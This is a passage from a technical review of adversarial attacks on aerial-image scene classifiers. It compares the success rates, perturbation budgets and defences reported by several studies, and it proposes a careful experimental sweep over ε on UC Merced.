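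Zhuang and colleagues attacked UC Merced tiles by adding a layer of artificial fog and adjusting its pattern with gradients. On every network, most of the chaparral tiles that changed label became forest. Chaparral is dense scrub, which looks much like forest from above. Other errors depended on the network, with ResNet50 often predicting golf course and DenseNet201 tending towards river. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024), which uses artificial clouds on the same dataset, also reports that the pattern of errors depends on both the network and the images.

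The 2021 study went further and concluded that neither the network nor the attack affects which classes the errors fall into. The fog and cloud results only partly support this. Confusions between classes that look alike seem to carry over from one network to another, but each network can also have its own most common wrong class.

Errors on attacked radar images of vehicles also concentrate in a few classes. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) tests an attack that imitates the way objects scatter radar waves. The network mistook each MSTAR vehicle mainly for two to five others. For example, it classified most attacked images of the D7 bulldozer as a ZIL131 truck, a ZSU234 anti-aircraft gun or a T62 tank. This concentration is fairly mild, because the study uses at most ten classes and so allows at most nine wrong answers for each vehicle.

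A small ε would by itself limit which wrong classes an attack can produce. To give a tile a particular wrong label, the attack has to close the gap between the scores of the correct class and that wrong class. By the linear estimate used earlier for the minimal perturbation, this requires an ε of about the gap divided by the L1 norm of the gap's gradient. Classes that require a larger ε than the attacker is allowed are out of reach, so the errors can only fall into the classes that need the smallest ε.

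This example uses an invented chaparral tile with three wrong classes. The last three columns show the lowest gap that an attack aimed at each class could reach. A negative gap means that the wrong class scores higher than chaparral.

| Wrong class | Gap before attack | L1 norm of gradient | Budget needed | Gap at 4/255 | Gap at 8/255 | Gap at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 2 | 200 | 2.6/255 | −1.1 | −4.3 | −10.5 |
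| River | 5 | 250 | 5.1/255 | +1.1 | −2.8 | −10.7 |
| Beach | 12 | 400 | 7.7/255 | +5.7 | −0.5 | −13.1 |

At 4/255, forest is the only possible error for any attack. At 8/255, all three classes are possible errors, but an attack that maximises the margin loss still produces forest. At 16/255, the same attack produces beach. Beach starts with the largest score gap, but that gap is the most sensitive to pixel changes, so a larger perturbation reduces it the most.

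Chen and colleagues wrote that the constraint on the perturbation keeps the new class near the original one. This means that the concentration of errors in a few classes is not peculiar to aerial images. Kurakin and colleagues saw the same thing on ImageNet, where untargeted attacks made the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. DeepFool targets the nearest class by design, so concentrated errors under DeepFool are not evidence that the dataset is unusual.

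The same calculation may also explain errors unrelated to resemblance. Most of the wrong labels in the 2019 study were "beach", and its opening figure shows an airplane that the network labels as a beach with 99.87% confidence. Chen and colleagues suggested that beaches might have special characteristics. A steep gradient towards that class, as in the table, could be the reason, but they did not measure gradients by class, and without ε readers cannot check whether the budget was large enough.

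Only a small part of the fog attack's change to the image steers the label, so the attack is not the counterexample it appears to be. The fog layer makes up 60% of each pixel's value, and the attack did change the predicted label from chaparral to forest. But most of the change to the image is the initial fog, which on its own does little harm to the networks' accuracy. The optimiser then takes 20 steps of 1/255 on the fog pattern, which after blending can shift a pixel by at most 9.6 grey levels, leaving aside the effect of smoothing.

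Wrong predictions can also concentrate in a few classes because the attacker adds one fixed pattern, called a universal perturbation, to every picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images* (2022), a single pattern made VGG19 assign over 88% of the validation images, from 38 classes, to three wrong classes. In a linear classifier, adding a pattern δ changes the score of class $k$ by $w_k\cdot\delta$ for every picture, so the class that gains most on one picture gains most on all of them. Deep networks are not linear, but a pattern that strongly raised the scores of the same few classes across pictures would have much the same effect.

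Selectivity describes only which classes an untargeted attack tends to produce, and an attacker who wants a different label can usually get it with a targeted attack. Zhuang and colleagues' targeted BIM reached the chosen class on 98.45% of UC Merced images. A tester who wants to know whether a dataset has some selectivity beyond what a small budget produces would have to repeat the untargeted attack at several values of ε and compare the errors with those the network makes on clean images. If the network already confuses chaparral and forest most often on clean images, the attack has only made an existing error more frequent.

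According to the survey by Xu and colleagues, Chen and co-workers used this pattern to build a detector that sets a separate confidence threshold for each class, based on the difference between the network's confidence on clean and attacked images. An attacker who knows the thresholds can aim for a class or confidence level that passes them. Selectivity also affects how much harm an untargeted attack does. Labelling chaparral as forest would slightly distort a vegetation map, while labelling an airplane as a beach would hide an aircraft, but each counts as one error in the fooling rate.

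## Perturbation size in the aerial experiments

The early attacks on scene classifiers mostly used one perturbation size or didn't report it, so they can't show how fast a classifier fails as ε grows. Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, compared three sizes. They trained 23 networks (19 convolutional networks and four vision transformers) on half of the AID tiles and attacked each one with FGSM at a "small", a "middle" and a "large" perturbation. At the small size, most networks kept more than 50% accuracy. As the perturbation grew, most fell below 30%.

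Neither the benchmark's description nor the discussion of its results gives an ε for the three sizes. The experiment therefore confirms that larger perturbations do more damage to scene classifiers, but it does not show whether the damage starts at one grey level or at ten.

### Rankings that change with size

The three perturbation sizes are more informative about which networks looked strongest. The table lists the five most accurate networks under each white-box attack. The networks whose names begin with ViT or Swin are the transformers.

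| Rank | FGSM, small | FGSM, middle | FGSM, large | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ViT-B/16 | ResNeXt-50 | ResNeXt-50 | ResNeXt-50 |
| 2 | ViT-B/32 | ResNeXt-101 | ResNeXt-101 | ShuffleNetV2-x2.0 |
| 3 | Swin-S | ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 |
| 4 | WRN-101-2 | WRN-101-2 | WRN-101-2 | DenseNet-169 |
| 5 | Swin-T | WRN-50-2 | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV3-L |

All four transformers rank in the top five at the small size, but none do at the other two. Mei and colleagues conclude that transformers resist attack better than convolutional networks, especially when the attacker computes the perturbation on a different network. Their white-box rankings support this only for the small FGSM perturbation and for the Carlini–Wagner attack, where the two ViTs ranked first and second. They also write that lightweight networks are easier to fool when the attacker has full access, but ShuffleNetV2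 and MobileNetV3, which belong to families they call lightweight, ranked in the top five under PGD.

AutoAttack left every network with less than 0.05% accuracy. Mei and colleagues say they used the same experimental settings for all their attacks. If that includes ε, nearly every tile had an adversarial example within ε, and the PGD ranking only shows on which networks a ten-step search most often failed to find one. The small FGSM perturbation may have been below that ε, so the transformers could really be more robust at that size. Running PGD or AutoAttack at the same small size would show whether they are.

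### What the papers state

Three other studies ran standard attacks on scene classifiers as baselines for new attacks. Zhuang and colleagues tested their fog attack, *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* tested an attack that draws clouds, and Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, tested a transfer attack. The table gives average success under the L∞ norm, over eight networks in the fog and cloud studies and four in the transfer study. Every attack in the table had access to the target's gradients except Square Attack, which used only the target's scores.

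| Study | Attack | Stated ε | Steps | UC Merced | NWPU-RESISC45 | AID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud study | FGSM | 0.05 | 1 | 69.85% | 81.93% | – |
| Cloud study | BIM | 0.05 | 5 of 0.005 | 99.09% | 99.49% | – |
| Cloud study | Square Attack | 0.05 | up to 3,000 queries | 98.74% | 99.81% | – |
| Xu and Ghamisi | FGSM | 1 | 1 | – | – | 71.6% |
| Xu and Ghamisi | BIM | 1 | 5 of 1 | – | – | 99.9% |
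| Zhuang and colleagues | FGSM | none | 1 | 65.38% | 83.06% | – |
| Zhuang and colleagues | BIM | none | not stated | 99.74% | 99.95% | – |
| Zhuang and colleagues | PGD | none | not stated | 99.77% | 99.97% | – |

None of the three studies states a pixel scale for ε. If the cloud study used the 0-to-1 scale, its ε was 12.75/255. Its BIM attack could use only half of that, because five steps of 0.005 change a pixel value by at most 0.025, or 6.4 grey levels. BIM still fooled the networks on 99.09% of UC Merced images, while FGSM fooled them on 69.85%, despite changing every pixel value by twice BIM's maximum. Nearly all the images therefore had adversarial examples within 6.4/255, yet FGSM failed on many of them at 12.75/255. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, also beat FGSM by a wide margin. BIM's success points to FGSM's single long step as the main cause and rules out gradient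 masking, which can produce a similar gap.

Li and colleagues' undefended network kept 72.7% accuracy on UC Merced at ε = 0.03, most likely because the attack was weak. The BIM result makes that explanation more convincing, since BIM fooled eight different networks on almost every image in the same dataset with a perturbation of at most 0.025.

### What follows from a success rate without ε

Zhuang and colleagues write that a higher success rate means a stronger attack "under the same perturbation constraint", but they give no constraint for FGSM, BIM or PGD. Their 99.77% figure therefore does not show how small a change is enough to fool a scene classifier.

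Some comparisons within the study are still useful if the three attacks used the same ε. On UC Merced, FGSM fooled AlexNet on 90.84% of images and ResNet50 on 43.64%, so a tester who used only FGSM would call ResNet50 much more robust. But BIM and PGD fooled both networks on every image, so where FGSM failed on ResNet50, a successful perturbation existed within ε and FGSM did not find it.

The difference between BIM and PGD is too small to mean anything. The eight networks made a total of 3,104 correct predictions on UC Merced test images before the attacks. The percentages work out to eight of these cases in which BIM failed and seven in which PGD did. Whatever the perturbation budget was, both attacks succeeded almost every time, so these results can't show whether random starts help on aerial scenes.

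The EfficientNet-B0 results also give a small reason to doubt that all the baselines had the same budget. BIM and PGD succeeded on all 389 correctly labelled images, while AutoAttack failed on five. AutoAttack is the stronger test, so I would expect it to succeed on those five too at an equal ε. A smaller budget for AutoAttack would explain the failures, but chance differences in the search would too.

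One might try to recover the missing ε by comparing FGSM's success with the results at 0.05. The two studies share five architectures.

| Network | UC Merced, ε = 0.05 | UC Merced, no stated ε | NWPU-RESISC45, ε = 0.05 | NWPU-RESISC45, no stated ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.14% | 90.84% | 98.59% | 91.12% |
| VGG16 | 91.56% | 74.49% | 97.19% | 87.20% |
| ResNet101 | 58.13% | 56.00% | 79.15% | 80.33% |
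| DenseNet121 | 66.94% | 57.72% | 81.68% | 84.25% |
| DenseNet201 | 63.32% | 60.61% | 70.51% | 83.79% |

Comparing the studies' rates can't establish the unstated ε. On UC Merced, all five rates are lower, which alone would suggest an ε below 0.05, but on NWPU-RESISC45 three of the five are higher. The studies also trained their networks with different optimisers and input sizes, and FGSM's success doesn't always rise with ε.

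### A budget of 1

Xu and Ghamisi set both ε and the step size to 1 for all their attacks, with five steps for the iterative ones. This most naturally means one grey level on the 0-to-255 scale, because a sign step of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale would push nearly every pixel value to its minimum or maximum, and the attacked pictures in the paper look much like the originals. But if the code worked on normalised pixels with a standard deviation of 0.225, a step of 1 would be about 57 grey levels. IARAI, the Austrian institute where the research took place, published instructions with the code for choosing the attack, network and dataset, but they include neither ε nor a pixel scale.

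The formulas add two more uncertainties. Xu and Ghamisi give two versions of FGSM, one that uses the sign of the gradient and one that divides the gradient by its largest entry, and say only that all methods used the L∞ norm. In the second version, only the pixel value with the largest derivative moves by the full ε. For example, if the derivatives were 10, 2 and −1, the pixel values would move by ε, 0.2ε and −0.1ε.

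The formula for the iterative attack keeps pixel values within the valid range but not within ε of the original image. Five steps of size 1 could therefore change a pixel value by 5, while FGSM could change it by only 1. If the code follows the formula, part of the gap between 71.6% and 99.9% comes from the larger perturbation.

Xu and Ghamisi's success rate is the share of all test images that the network misclassifies after the attack, including those it misclassified before. Including them makes little difference for white-box attacks. DenseNet121 misclassified 55.04% of AID test images under FGSM and 4.50% without an attack, so the success rate among images it originally classified correctly was about 53%. The inclusion matters more when most attacks fail. FGSM images made on AlexNet had a success rate of 11.92% against DenseNet201, which already misclassified 3.70% of the clean images.

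Their own method, Mixup-Attack, is meant for targets whose gradients the attacker can't compute. Different networks tend to detect similar edges and textures in their first layers, so the attack aims there instead of at the class scores:

1. Average ten training images from different classes into one blurred mixture.
2. Run the mixture and the image under attack through the first pooling layer of a substitute network.
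3. Change the image so that its features at that layer resemble those of the mixture, with a small added term that raises the cross-entropy loss.
4. Repeat for five steps with momentum.

Xu and Ghamisi generated adversarial examples from UC Merced images on ResNet18 and tested them on Inception-v3. Using cross-entropy alone caused errors on 31.71% of images. Adding the feature term raised this to 64.57%, and momentum raised it to 70.86%. When ResNet18 itself was the target, Mixup-Attack was weaker than BIM, at 83.33% compared with 100%.

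UAE-RS is a released, fixed set of attacked images made on ResNet18 with a variant of the attack that combines strips of several images instead of averaging them. DenseNet201's accuracy falls from 97.33% on the clean UC Merced images to 26.38% on their attacked versions in UAE-RS. A new classifier that does well on UAE-RS has withstood only a transfer attack at one perturbation size.

*GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same method against models that answer questions about aerial images in words. It applies BIM's sign steps and clipping under an L∞ budget. The attacker uses gradients from public image encoders to alter a picture so that the encoders' internal representation of it resembles that of a chosen target picture, then gives the altered picture to a different model. Success is harder to define here than for a scene classifier, because the answer is free text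 and the tester has to decide how closely it must match the target. Reports of a success rate should therefore state this matching rule as well as ε.

### Fog and clouds instead of ε

The fog and cloud attacks have no ε at all. Zhuang and colleagues start with a random fog pattern $C$, whiten it slightly to get a fog layer $F$, and blend that with the image:

$$F = 0.8\,C + 0.2, \qquad x' = 0.6\,F + 0.4\,x$$

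The 0.6 is the fog density. The change to a pixel value is therefore $0.6\,(F - x)$, which depends on how bright the pixel was. A black pixel under pure white fog rises by 0.6, or 153 grey levels, while one that already matches the fog doesn't change.

An ε of 8/255 is an upper limit, so an attack that needs only 2/255 can stop there, but a fog density of 0.6 puts 60% fog on every image, even if less would have been enough. A larger ε also allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Thicker fog can't reproduce an image with thinner fog unless the fog itself contains the detail it hides. Even a perfect fog attack could therefore succeed on some images at a low density and fail on them at a higher one.

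The fog attack averaged 96.79% on UC Merced and PGD averaged 99.77%, but these averages can't be used to rank the attacks, because neither attack's set of permitted images contains the other's. Fog may alter a pixel value by over a hundred grey levels, but it can't produce the fine patterns that PGD uses. Fog also hides part of the scene, so some errors would happen without any optimisation. Zhuang and colleagues found that most networks kept more than 90% of their clean accuracy under plain fog at a density of 0.6.

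Given that measurement, a fairer comparison would treat the plain foggy picture as the original and run PGD on it with ε = 9.6/255, the most the fog attack's optimiser can change a pixel. One could then compare PGD's success rate with the fog attack's.

Plain fog also matters for the transfer results, which are the study's main claim. Zhuang and colleagues made adversarial examples on three networks and tested them on five others. On NWPU-RESISC45, the optimised fog averaged 83.74%, against 76.25% for the best norm-bounded method. On UC Merced, it led by only 51.58% to 50.60%. Almost all of that lead came from AlexNet, where the fog scored 44.20% and the norm-bounded method 19.41%. The fog did worse than the norm-bounded method on the three newest of the five. Without the error rate of plain fog on each target, readers can't tell how much of AlexNet's 44.20% was due to the optimised pattern.

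The attack in the cloud study needs no gradients. It describes a cloud with 58 numbers, one of which sets its thickness, and improves them by differential evolution:

1. Generate 100 random clouds, and record the network's confidence in the correct class for each cloudy image.
2. Make new candidates by adding the difference between two clouds to a third and mixing the result with an existing cloud.
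3. Keep a candidate if it does better than the cloud it would replace, counting both the lower confidence and a penalty for changing the image.
4. Stop when the label changes or the number of queries reaches 3,000.

The clouds fooled the eight networks on 90.72% of UC Merced images and 94.73% of NWPU-RESISC45 images. Successful attacks on NWPU-RESISC45 took 149 queries on average. The search starts from random clouds and tests 100 per round, so clouds that it had barely begun to improve must have fooled the networks on many images. Testing purely random clouds of the same thickness would show how much the optimisation adds to the success rate.

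A cloud can supply up to 65% of a pixel's value, and the authors concede that its L2 and L∞ norms are larger than those of the attacks they compare it with. They argue that norms are a poor measure here because clouds look natural in a satellite picture. This objection is sensible, but neither this study nor the fog study asked people whether the clouds looked real or the scene remained recognisable.

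### Compression and smoothing

Zhuang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary image processing removes the perturbations. They attacked UC Merced images, then applied either JPEG compression at a quality of 50 out of 100 or total variation minimisation, which dropped half the pixels at random and reconstructed a smooth picture from the rest. The table gives attack success before and after each treatment.

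| Network and treatment | PGD | AutoAttack | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, untreated | 100% | 100% | 96.62% |
| ResNet50, JPEG | 21.6% | 28.1% | 30.1% |
| DenseNet121, untreated | 100% | 100% | 96.46% |
| DenseNet121, smoothing | 23.8% | 22.8% | 68.3% |

JPEG compression undid nearly four fifths of PGD's successes on ResNet50, leaving 21.6%. This is a weak test of JPEG as a defence, because the attacker computed the perturbations for the undefended network. An attacker who knew about the defences could use BPDA against the compression, and BPDA with EOT against the random smoothing, and would probably succeed much more often.

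The figures also lack a baseline for the errors that compression and smoothing can cause on clean images. Reconstructing a picture from half its pixels could reduce accuracy considerably, particularly if the picture is already foggy. The fog's 68.3% may therefore include errors that smoothing and plain fog cause together. On ResNet50 under JPEG, the fog's lead over AutoAttack is about eight images out of 385.

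The cloud study used the same dataset and the same JPEG quality of 50, but found that compression had very little effect on BIM. Perturbation size is one possible reason for the difference. JPEG rounds off weak patterns more readily than strong ones, so it would remove more of PGD's changes if their unstated ε was small. The number of steps could also matter. Five small sign steps produce something fairly close to a weaker FGSM image, and FGSM's changes survived printing and photography best in Kurakin's experiments. Neither explanation can be tested from the published numbers, because one study doesn't report ε and the networks differ.

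### A sweep for UC Merced

An experiment that answers the question these studies leave open would require few resources. The design below uses Zhuang and colleagues' split, which puts 80 tiles of each class in the training set and 20 in the test set, for a total of 420 test images.

1. Fine-tune the network on the training tiles, and attack only the test tiles.
2. Make resizing and normalisation the first layers of the model, and set ε on the 0-to-1 scale.
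3. Run all three attacks at six budgets, with the settings in the table. FGSM takes one step of ε. BIM takes 20 steps of ε/4 from the original image. PGD does the same from five random starts.
4. Clip to the budget and the valid range after every step, and check the size of the final change.
5. Repeat BIM and PGD with a margin loss on any image that survives, in case the cross-entropy gradient has vanished.
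6. Round the attacked images to 8 bits, classify them again, and report both results.

| ε | FGSM step | BIM and PGD step | Longest L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 0.5/255 | 0.125/255 | 0.87 |
| 1/255 | 1/255 | 0.25/255 | 1.7 |
| 2/255 | 2/255 | 0.5/255 | 3.5 |
| 4/255 | 4/255 | 1/255 | 7.0 |
| 8/255 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 13.9 |
| 16/255 | 16/255 | 4/255 | 27.8 |

The last column assumes that the attack can change all 196,608 values of a 256 × 256 colour tile. Because the step size grows with ε, BIM and PGD can cross the whole permitted range at every value of ε. The result at 0.5/255 applies mainly to software that accepts unrounded pixel values.

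For a network that labels 385 test images correctly, steps 3 and 4 take about 280,000 gradients. That is a little over three times as many as Zhuang and colleagues needed to fine-tune one network, which took 50 passes over 1,680 training images.

In the cloud study, BIM with a reach of 6.4/255 fooled ordinary networks on 99% of images. This suggests that BIM and PGD will fool them on close to 100% at 8/255 and 16/255, so those two budgets will mostly show how FGSM behaves when its step is too long. Differences between networks should appear at 4/255 and below, where extra budgets would be worth adding. As a check on the code, the tester can also run PGD at 128/255, a budget large enough to turn every tile plain grey, which would limit any classifier to 20 correct labels out of 420.

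One test image changes accuracy by about 0.24 percentage points, so the second decimal place in the published tables is meaningless as a measure of general robustness. FGSM's 43.64% success rate on ResNet50, for example, is 168 successes out of 385, with a 95% confidence interval of 38.8% to 48.6% (Wilson's method). BIM succeeded on all 385 images, but that result is still compatible with up to about 0.8% of similar images surviving the attack. Results for a single class are much less certain, because each class has 20 test images and one image changes its accuracy by five percentage points.

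Comparisons between attacks are more precise than this because all the attacks are run on the same images. To compare two attacks, the tester should count the images on which only one succeeds. For FGSM and BIM on ResNet50, there are 217 such images, and BIM succeeds on all of them.

The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test images. Another training run would produce a somewhat different network, with its own gradients and errors. Five-fold cross-validation helps with both sources of uncertainty. The tester divides the 2,100 tiles into five groups, trains five networks, and attacks each network on the group left out of its training. Every tile then serves once as a test image, and the interval around a result like FGSM's 43.64% shrinks from about five points either side to a little over two.
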